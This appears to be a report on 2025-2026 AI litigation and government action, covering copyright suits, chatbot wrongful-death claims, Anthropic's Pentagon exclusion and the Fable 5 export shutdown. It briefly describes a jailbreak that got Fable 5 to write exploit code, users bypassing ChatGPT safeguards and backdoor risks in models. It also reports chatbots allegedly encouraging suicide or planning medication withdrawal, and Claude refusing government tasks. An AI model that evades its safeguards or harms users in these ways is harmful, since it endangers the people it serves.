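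The Justice Department sided with OpenAI in September, arguing that the public benefits of training models on news articles "far outweigh any competitive harm" and citing national security, according to Boston 25 News' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*. A Times spokesman said the administration was siding with "a handful of trillion-dollar AI companies" against the creators whose work they had stolen. The government's view doesn't bind the judge, but it gives the developers, which face government pressure elsewhere, support on the legal question that could cost them the most.

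The Times has stronger evidence of market harm than the plaintiffs had in *Kadrey*, and much of it comes from the defendants. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that OpenAI's products were "largely substitutive" and posed an "existential threat" to publishers. Microsoft found that people clicked through to the Times and the Daily News 83 to 93 percent less often from its Copilot chatbot than from its ordinary search engine. Digiday's *Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense* quotes one consultant who thinks Turley's admission probably destroys the fair use defence, but other lawyers told Digiday that the documents fell short of destroying it. Several of the article's most confident sources represent publishers.

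The click figures are striking, but they don't settle the matter because they measure what happens when a chatbot answers a question, which it could do by looking up an article it never trained on. Copyright also protects an article's wording, not its facts. A reader who learns an election result from Copilot has no need to visit the Times, even if Microsoft and OpenAI copied nothing protected. The licensing deals may be better evidence. Digiday lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta, Perplexity and Mistral as companies that have paid publishers for content, so the Times can argue that free copying deprives it of fees that other publishers collect. OpenAI can respond that a company may buy a licence for convenience, or to avoid a lawsuit, without conceding that it needs one.

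### The ChatGPT logs

A lawsuit can harm a developer long before a court rules on it. During discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence, the Times and the other publishers wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles.

In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally erases a conversation within 30 days of a user deleting it, so the order forced it to store conversations that its customers believed were gone. The version sold to large businesses was exempt. OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy commitments, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

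The parties then disputed which conversations OpenAI had to hand over. The publishers had asked for 120 million, and OpenAI had proposed a sample of 20 million. OpenAI later tried to provide only those in the sample that matched search terms related to the plaintiffs' work. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample after removing identifying details, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

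OpenAI said that 99.99 percent of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. If so, only about 2,000 of the 20 million were relevant, and the rest belonged to people who had no part in the dispute. Removing names gives limited protection when people type their medical history or their employer's plans into the chat. But the publishers needed the irrelevant conversations too, because nobody could work out how common copying was without them, and OpenAI's defence depended partly on copying being rare.

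Plaintiffs can also obtain internal messages through discovery, and once a court unseals them, plaintiffs in other cases can read them. Tom's Hardware reports that the Times' lawyers found an exchange in which an OpenAI researcher described a "hack to get around nytimes paywall" and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied "ah nice".

### Injuries to users and whether a chatbot is a product

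In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

Many similar suits followed. California's courts grouped *Raine* with eleven other cases under one judge. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight of them, using the motion that led to the grouping. Five concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. By 1 December 2026 there were 33 coordinated cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

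In these cases, each family has its own claim and must prove what caused that particular death or injury, so liability doesn't grow as it did in *Bartz*. No law sets an amount per victim, so juries decide on compensation, and they can add punitive damages for especially bad conduct. Thirty-three cases at an assumed $10 million each would come to $330 million, less than a quarter of the Anthropic settlement. But ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and nobody knows how many could bring a similar claim.

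The plaintiffs' best claim is product liability, under which a manufacturer can be responsible for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. They must show that a defective design or a failure to warn of a danger caused the harm. If ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, they have to rely more on negligence, which requires proving that OpenAI was careless. Some families also allege that OpenAI broke California's criminal law against encouraging suicide, and that this should count as evidence of negligence.

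Courts have traditionally applied product liability to physical goods. But in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.AI, a company that offers chatbots with invented personalities. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling.

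A trial about social media has since strengthened the plaintiffs' position. A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young user, and in June 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* explains that she found substantial evidence of harm from Instagram's design, regardless of the content on it. That distinction helped the plaintiff overcome defences based on Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post, and on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Meta expects to win on appeal.

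A chatbot developer will find it harder to use Section 230 as a defense than a social media company would, because the chatbot writes its own answers. But plaintiffs will also find it harder to separate a chatbot's design from its content. A court can consider Instagram's endless scrolling apart from the posts, but when a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice, the harm comes from the words themselves. The families will argue that OpenAI designed the model to be agreeable and to keep people talking, and OpenAI will argue that the families are suing over speech.

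The parents of Bowen Wan, an Amazon engineer with epilepsy, allege in a wrongful death lawsuit against OpenAI that ChatGPT made a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her seizure medication. She died two days after her last dose. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, the parents' lawyers point out that OpenAI's published rules for its models let users override some guidance on medical advice but not the ban on reproducing copyrighted text. The lawyers conclude that OpenAI knew how to build a firm limit and chose not to build one for medicine.

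This argument cleverly uses a precaution against copyright suits as evidence in a suit over a death, but it proves less than it seems to. A ban on reproducing song lyrics inconveniences users very little, whereas a ban on discussing medicines would frustrate many people with sensible questions. The parents would have a stronger case if they could show that OpenAI could have blocked plans for stopping a prescription without blocking much else. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that Wan had used a model it has since discontinued. It had not yet answered in court when the suit became public in October.

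OpenAI has made its fullest defence in Florida, where victims' families and survivors have sued over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argues that ChatGPT isn't a product and that a chatbot's developer isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and OpenAI asked the court in late November to dismiss those as well. The argument about factual information seems strong if ChatGPT told the gunman only what he could have found in a library. It would be much weaker if the transcripts showed that the model had helped him plan, as one victim's widow alleges.

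State governments have found a claim that may avoid the product question. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI that shared much of the same text. Florida had sued in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main accusation is that OpenAI deceived the public, and parents in particular, by saying its products were safe when they were not. The states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. A state that sues for deception doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, and consumer laws often allow a penalty for each violation. If a court counted 100,000 misled parents as separate violations, at an assumed $5,000 each, the penalties would total $500 million.

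The attorneys general also cite OpenAI's admissions about the break-in at Hugging Face, and Iowa has brought a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents. When a developer reports an incident to a regulator or explains it to the public, plaintiffs may therefore use those statements in lawsuits against it.

### Suits among rivals and founders

Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit and gave it tens of millions of dollars. He later sued, claiming that its leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose and unjustly enriched themselves by turning it into a business. Unjust enrichment is measured by the defendant's gain rather than the plaintiff's loss, so the amount Musk sought grew with OpenAI's value. Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, puts that amount at $150 billion.

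Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI because he sued too late. On 18 May 2026, nine jurors in Oakland took less than two hours to reach that finding, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it. The late filing was a complete defence to those claims, but the jurors never considered whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, so OpenAI can't cite the verdict as a judgment that its conversion into a business was proper.

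Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers then closed the case, but Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, which cites her later orders, shows that a second phase continued. Musk and xAI claim that OpenAI and Microsoft harmed competition by discouraging OpenAI's investors from backing rivals, and through exclusive arrangements for technology and computing. Gonzalez Rogers expressed doubt about these claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI, but wanted fuller arguments before deciding. She appointed a mediator in July. Musk and xAI deny OpenAI's counterclaims of unfair competition and interference with its business.

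X and xAI brought another antitrust case in Texas, over Apple's agreement with OpenAI to build ChatGPT into the iPhone. To win, they must show that the agreement unreasonably restricted competition, typically by closing off a substantial part of the market to rivals such as xAI's Grok. Showing that xAI wanted the same deal for Grok would not be enough. Federal antitrust law triples whatever damages they prove, so $1 billion in proven damages would cost OpenAI $3 billion.

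OpenAI says its agreement with Apple isn't exclusive, which would seriously weaken the case. The Musk companies say a jury should decide whether it was exclusive in practice and how much of the market it closed off (Koenig, 2026, *X Says OpenAI Can't Nix IPhone Placement Antitrust Case*). Apple left the case in September under a confidential settlement. The trial against OpenAI is due to begin on 15 March 2027 and last no more than three or four days, unless the judge ends the case first.

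xAI also accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets through employees it had hired. Such a claim requires more than proof that an engineer left with confidential files. xAI had to show that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used them. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit on 15 June 2026 because xAI had not plausibly alleged this, even in a revised complaint, as Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* explains. She did not let xAI try again. OpenAI then asked for $1 million in legal fees and didn't get them, because the claims had failed without being "objectively specious", in the words of Konnath (2026), in *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*. A rival can therefore make OpenAI spend about $1 million on an unsuccessful case and leave it with the bill.

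OpenAI describes Musk's lawsuits as an attempt to hold back a competitor. He certainly has a commercial motive, but that doesn't settle whether his antitrust claims are right. Rivals are often best placed to notice an exclusive deal and have the most to gain from exaggerating it.

Customers have also brought antitrust claims. One group has sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, alleging that the September calls to "pace the frontier" amounted to an illegal agreement to slow AI development. In November, a judge refused xAI's request to separate its part of the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies made an agreement and didn't merely endorse the same idea in public. This may be difficult, but the suit gives every developer a reason to consult its lawyers before discussing a slowdown with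 competitors, even for safety reasons.

### Whether large settlements keep out newcomers

Copyright damages depend on the number of works copied, not the size of the company, whereas the EU's fines generally rise with turnover. A start-up that downloaded the same 482,000 books as Anthropic would face the same $362 million minimum in damages, and one with $200 million in the bank could not pay it. Anthropic could afford its settlement. It had announced $13 billion in new investment that same week in September 2025, nearly nine times the amount it agreed to pay.

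Plaintiffs' lawyers have less reason to sue a company that can't pay, but a competitor that wants a small company out of business may still sue it. Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence, a legal-research start-up, in 2020 for using its material to train an AI search tool. Ross shut down in early 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit, four years before a judge ruled against its fair use defence. One case doesn't establish a pattern, but it shows that litigation can close a small AI company before any judgment.

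Newcomers can avoid Anthropic's mistake by buying books and scanning them, which Alsup's ruling allows. At an assumed $20 per book to buy and scan, 482,000 books would cost less than $10 million, under 1 percent of the settlement. A start-up can also build on an open-weight model and avoid collecting most of the training data, although it would still have to worry about what that model had memorised.

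The outcome of the Times case will probably matter more to newcomers than the size of Anthropic's payment. If developers can train on lawfully acquired text without permission, the settlement is mostly a penalty for piracy, which a careful start-up can avoid. If they need a licence from every major publisher, Google and OpenAI can spread the cost over their many customers, while a start-up would have to pay before it had any customers.

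## Exclusion from government work: Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US government can hurt a developer much faster than a plaintiff can, because a plaintiff has to convince a court first. The government is both a customer and a regulator, and it issues the approvals a company needs to sell to it. In February 2026 it used these powers against Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for two purposes.

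The government can stop buying from a supplier, but unlike an ordinary customer, it can also tell other companies not to use the supplier's products. Its approvals matter most for classified work. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting the clearance such work requires, according to Judge Rita Lin's ruling in the dispute, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

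That power over other companies has by far the greatest reach. The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that losing its business with federal agencies and defence contractors would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions". Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times a year's income from the agreement. Anthropic made the estimate to support its lawsuit, so it had a reason to overestimate, but the government didn't rebut it. In June the government used a different power, export controls, against Anthropic's Fable 5.

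### How a contract dispute became a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. It signed the $200 million agreement that July.

Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude in ways that other customers could not, including for offensive cyber operations. But its terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. Lin found that these two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

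In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

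The Pentagon has said that it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Both sides still cared about who would decide how Claude could be used in future. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services, so letting Anthropic keep its limits would have meant making an exception.

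Hegseth met Dario Amodei and other Anthropic executives on 24 February. He called their concerns "understandable" but gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If they refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that lets an agency bar a supplier's products from its systems and its contractors' work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. This account comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, and the government did not dispute it in court.

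Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. Some agencies, including the Pentagon, would have six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation on X and declared that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

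The Pentagon completed the paperwork afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days, by 1 September.

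### What the Defense Production Act permits

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president make a company accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison.

The Act clearly lets the government have its orders filled first, but it is less clear whether the government can also change the terms of sale. Under the regulations for these orders, a supplier can usually decline an order if the buyer won't accept the supplier's regular terms or if the supplier doesn't sell the item, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of its regular terms.

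The two limits were only contractual, so the Pentagon could have ordered the existing Claude Gov and asked a court to disregard a clause. It would have had a harder case if it had wanted Claude retrained to stop refusing certain requests, because it would have been ordering a product that didn't exist.

Hegseth never invoked the Act, but his threat to do so damaged the government's case. Lin thought it inconsistent to treat Anthropic as essential to national security and then, days later, as a danger to it. That inconsistency undermines the claim that Anthropic might commit sabotage, since nobody would force a suspected saboteur to supply military software. It is a weaker argument against concerns about dependence, because the more an army needs a product, the more it should fear that the supplier might withhold it.

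### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon can make a serious argument that doesn't depend on sabotage. An army plans operations around what its equipment will do. If a model refuses a lawful task partway through an operation, the commander may have no time to find another, and neither the buyer nor the developer can list in advance every request that a model will refuse. According to Lawfare, the government was concerned about undisclosed guardrails in Anthropic's products. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two appeals judges suggested at a hearing in May that the unpredictability of AI and the Pentagon's distrust of the vendor might be enough to justify the label.

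The dispute also raises a question of democratic authority, because voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law on surveillance or weapons, but neither can replace Anthropic's chief executive. Joel Thayer of the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) to a vendor that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to either limit. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

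These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from another company, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it switch. They don't by themselves justify telling contractors what to use. To justify that, the government's lawyers argued that ending its own contracts would not remove the risk from Anthropic as a subcontractor. A defence company could still build Claude into a system it delivered to the Pentagon. This seems to be the best argument for doing more than cancelling contracts, but Lin noted that Michael's memo had not mentioned it.

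### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth based his determination on two procurement laws, and a company has to challenge a determination under each law in a different court. The law firm Jones Walker explains that Anthropic challenged the use of the older law in Lin's court in California, while disputes under the newer one go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. An excluded supplier has 60 days to file there, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026).

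| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (2011) | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What Congress wanted to protect | National security systems | Covered information technology products |
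| Result | Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026 | The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon, 2 to 1, on 25 September 2026 |

Both laws require the secretary to find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

### Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. She held that the 2011 law concerns hidden attacks, such as malicious code, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She also held that asking awkward questions or insisting on contract terms doesn't make a supplier an adversary.

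The technical evidence strongly favoured Anthropic. Michael's memo claimed that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic's witnesses said that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon must test and approve each new version. The government produced no evidence to the contrary. Michael repeated the shut-off claim in a declaration on 17 March but left it out of another a week later. By the time of Lin's final ruling, the government relied on the argument that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

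The Pentagon had also skipped steps that the law requires. Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work, but his letters contained no such discussion. The Pentagon's rules call for a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but it used the assessment by Michael, who was still negotiating the contract. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

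Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in breach of the First Amendment. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the punishment, and the government then had to show that it would have done the same without them. Anthropic could easily show this motive because Michael's memo cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the higher risk.

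The government answered that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and that officials acted only when it refused the contract term. But the two limits had also been in place for about two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk. The timing doesn't show which explanation is right, because the refusal and the public quarrel came to a head in the same week. The breadth of the punishment is better evidence, because a failed negotiation explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude but not why the Treasury had to stop as well.

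Lin found that the government had also violated due process by giving Anthropic no chance to respond before acting. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude and left it free to change suppliers through ordinary procurement.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The war, with Iran, had begun within days of the dispute.

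In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. His central argument concerned the word "manipulate", which he took to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). (The CCIA filed a brief for Anthropic.) By this definition, Anthropic manipulates Claude's design and operation because it trains Claude in ways that prevent it from performing certain tasks. Katsas wrote that the law is about "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He accepted that Lin could reasonably find no hostile motive, according to the National Law Review, but held that the 2018 law doesn't require one.

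By then, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after installation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority also cited occasions when Claude had refused government tasks. The incident that the government had stressed to Lin occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It involved the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it.

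The majority's point about training does not fit the facts well. According to Lin, the limits on surveillance and weapons were in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them through the model. The point therefore seems to depend on other refusals, or on what Anthropic might build into a later version, rather than on the two limits that started the dispute.

The majority also allowed Hegseth to make a "clean break" rather than review each use of Claude separately, which would have been slow and costly. It held that urgency excused the lack of notice, and that Anthropic had been able to respond afterwards, though its answers changed nothing. On free speech, it found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's advocacy and the exclusion. It attributed the exclusion to the failed contract talks, an explanation Lin had rejected.

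Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the meaning of the statute. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that it covers only deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation.

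The majority's reading has some support in the text. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, whereas the older law said "an adversary", and it listed "extract data" without saying that the extraction must be malicious. But if manipulating a model just means controlling how it works, every developer manipulates every model it trains, and the definition covers every developer. The only remaining protection is the requirement that exclusion be necessary, which the court left largely to Hegseth's judgement. Under Henderson's reading, the Pentagon could still exclude a saboteur, and it could stop buying from an uncooperative supplier through ordinary purchasing decisions.

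### Consequences for closed and open models

The majority's reasoning applies even more clearly to an ordinary closed service, which the developer can change or withdraw at will, than to Claude Gov. The National Law Review's account points out that a software company that suspends customers for non-payment could also count as a risk, because it might "deny" the government access. OpenAI and Google are protected mainly because the Pentagon is satisfied with their terms, which gives them a strong reason to avoid a dispute with it.

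An open-weight supplier would avoid only part of this risk. If the Pentagon ran its own copy of Muse Spark Open, Meta would have no control over that copy. But Meta would still have trained the model, and if training a model to refuse requests is manipulation, that would apply to Meta even though the Pentagon held the weights. The two could also still disagree over which uses Meta's licence permits. Claude Gov was already close to this situation, since Anthropic couldn't alter the installed model, and the majority still upheld the exclusion.

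Open weights might help more with the requirement to consider less intrusive measures. The Pentagon could retrain an open model to remove unwanted refusals, which would be less intrusive than banning its supplier. But retraining would not reliably remove a hidden backdoor. The risk of a backdoor in a Chinese open-weight model might satisfy even the narrower 2011 law, because the Pentagon could more plausibly describe the developer as an adversary or as subject to one.

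### Who took the work

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The Pentagon already had agreements from 2025 with OpenAI, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Hegseth had told Anthropic that "many other vendors" had never raised the concerns Anthropic had.

The terms of OpenAI's new deal are less clear. In a memo to staff that The Information published, Amodei called the "safety layer" OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon "safety theater". OpenAI had just won work that Anthropic had lost, so his description is poor evidence of what the contract contained. Hegseth's January policy, which required "any lawful use" in every contract for AI services, is better evidence. OpenAI would have had to accept those words unless the Pentagon made an exception. A safety layer could still block some requests, but after the D.C. Circuit's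 ruling, a refusal that annoyed the Pentagon could expose OpenAI to the same treatment as Anthropic.

Some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Anthropic also lost work outside defence. One of its partners switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

Even so, the government did not entirely stop working with Anthropic. In April, White House officials discussed collaborating on Anthropic's Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation, but government lawyers later argued before Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated.

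### What contractors must do, and what happens next

The exclusion applies to contractors through clauses in their contracts. Under these clauses, a contractor may have to find out where it uses Anthropic's products for government work, report this, and stop if the Pentagon tells it to. The ban covers use "as part of the performance of the contract", which plainly includes using Claude to write software for a missile system. It is less clear whether it includes using Claude to run the payroll program that pays the engineers who work on the missile.

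Contractors have also received requests to certify that they don't use Anthropic's products. The requests vary in wording, and a wrong answer to the government can be costly, so some companies will probably remove Claude altogether, according to the National Law Review. Their caution would partly recreate Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, which the government conceded he had no authority to impose.

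Both rulings stood in mid-November. Contractors could not use Claude on Pentagon work covered by the exclusion, but Lin's ruling had removed the legal basis for the wider boycott and for the orders that most agencies issued after Trump's post. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Such requests rarely succeed, but the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most because the judges disagreed with each other and with Lin.

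The government had separately appealed Lin's temporary order to the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The D.C. Circuit has no authority over Lin's court. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin on free speech, two appeals courts would have reached opposite conclusions about why the government punished Anthropic, and the Supreme Court might have to choose between them.

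## Export controls on a released model: the Fable 5 shutdown

In June 2026, while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon's ban in court, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop giving foreign nationals access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone within hours, and the public could not use Fable 5 again until 1 July. The Pentagon's ban mostly affected agencies and their contractors, whereas this order took a commercial product away from customers around the world. The order was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

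### How the licence power works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before civilian goods, software or technical information leave the country. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations.

BIS usually controls a product by adding it to a public list. An exporter looks up its product, checks the destination and the buyer, and applies for a licence if the rules require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments also review applications.

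An "is informed" letter is much faster. BIS privately informs one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect immediately, with no public comment period. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the letters do not need formal approval from the other three departments.

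The deemed-export rule extends these controls to people inside the United States. If a company shows controlled source code to a French engineer who works in San Francisco on a temporary visa, the law treats this as an export to France. The rule does not apply to US citizens or lawful permanent residents. An AI developer can make many such exports in an ordinary working day because many of its researchers are foreign nationals.

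### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had chosen a voluntary approach. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, his executive order of 2 June told agencies to design a framework by 1 August under which developers could share their most advanced models with the government up to 30 days before release. Developers could also work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get the model first. The order also created a clearinghouse for agencies to share information about software vulnerabilities. Transformer's opinion piece *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that the White House had said it was not imposing mandatory licensing.

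Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, more than seven weeks before the framework was due. The company said it had already done much of what the framework would call for, and that before the launch the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards.

### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differed only in their safeguards, as did the later 5.2 versions. Anyone could use Fable, but Anthropic gave Mythos only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

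Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable that got past some of its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to the government. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, so it had little to gain from a malicious complaint.

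The government seems to have asked Anthropic to act before ordering it to. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the company refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* repeats a similar account that an official gave Axios. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. Both accounts could be true, since a company might well refuse to withdraw its main product based only on a conversation.

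The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The department gave the company 90 minutes, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed an "individually-validated license" to give any foreign national access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report. He did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary.

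Anthropic could not comply by blocking foreign internet addresses, because the order also covered foreign nationals in the United States, including its own employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Many requests come through other companies' software, and Anthropic may not know which employee at those companies wrote a given request.

Even a good nationality check would have let many people through. Suppose that Fable had 100 million users, half of them foreign nationals, and that Anthropic could classify 99 percent of them correctly. It would still have given 500,000 foreign nationals access without a licence. (These numbers are invented, although Anthropic said it had deployed the model to "hundreds of millions of people".)

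Reddie suggests that the complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose, since it made the harm caused by the order obvious to every customer. Anthropic could perhaps have kept serving a few American organisations that could vouch for their staff. But that seems hard to arrange on a Friday evening, and any mistake could have exposed the company to prosecution.

### What worried the government

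Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had demonstrated a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concern.

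The government could have made a good security argument using Anthropic's own claims. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards keep Fable's users from the same abilities. Anthropic also thinks somebody will probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. An official who learned of a gap in the safeguards within three days of release might reasonably have worried about a larger one.

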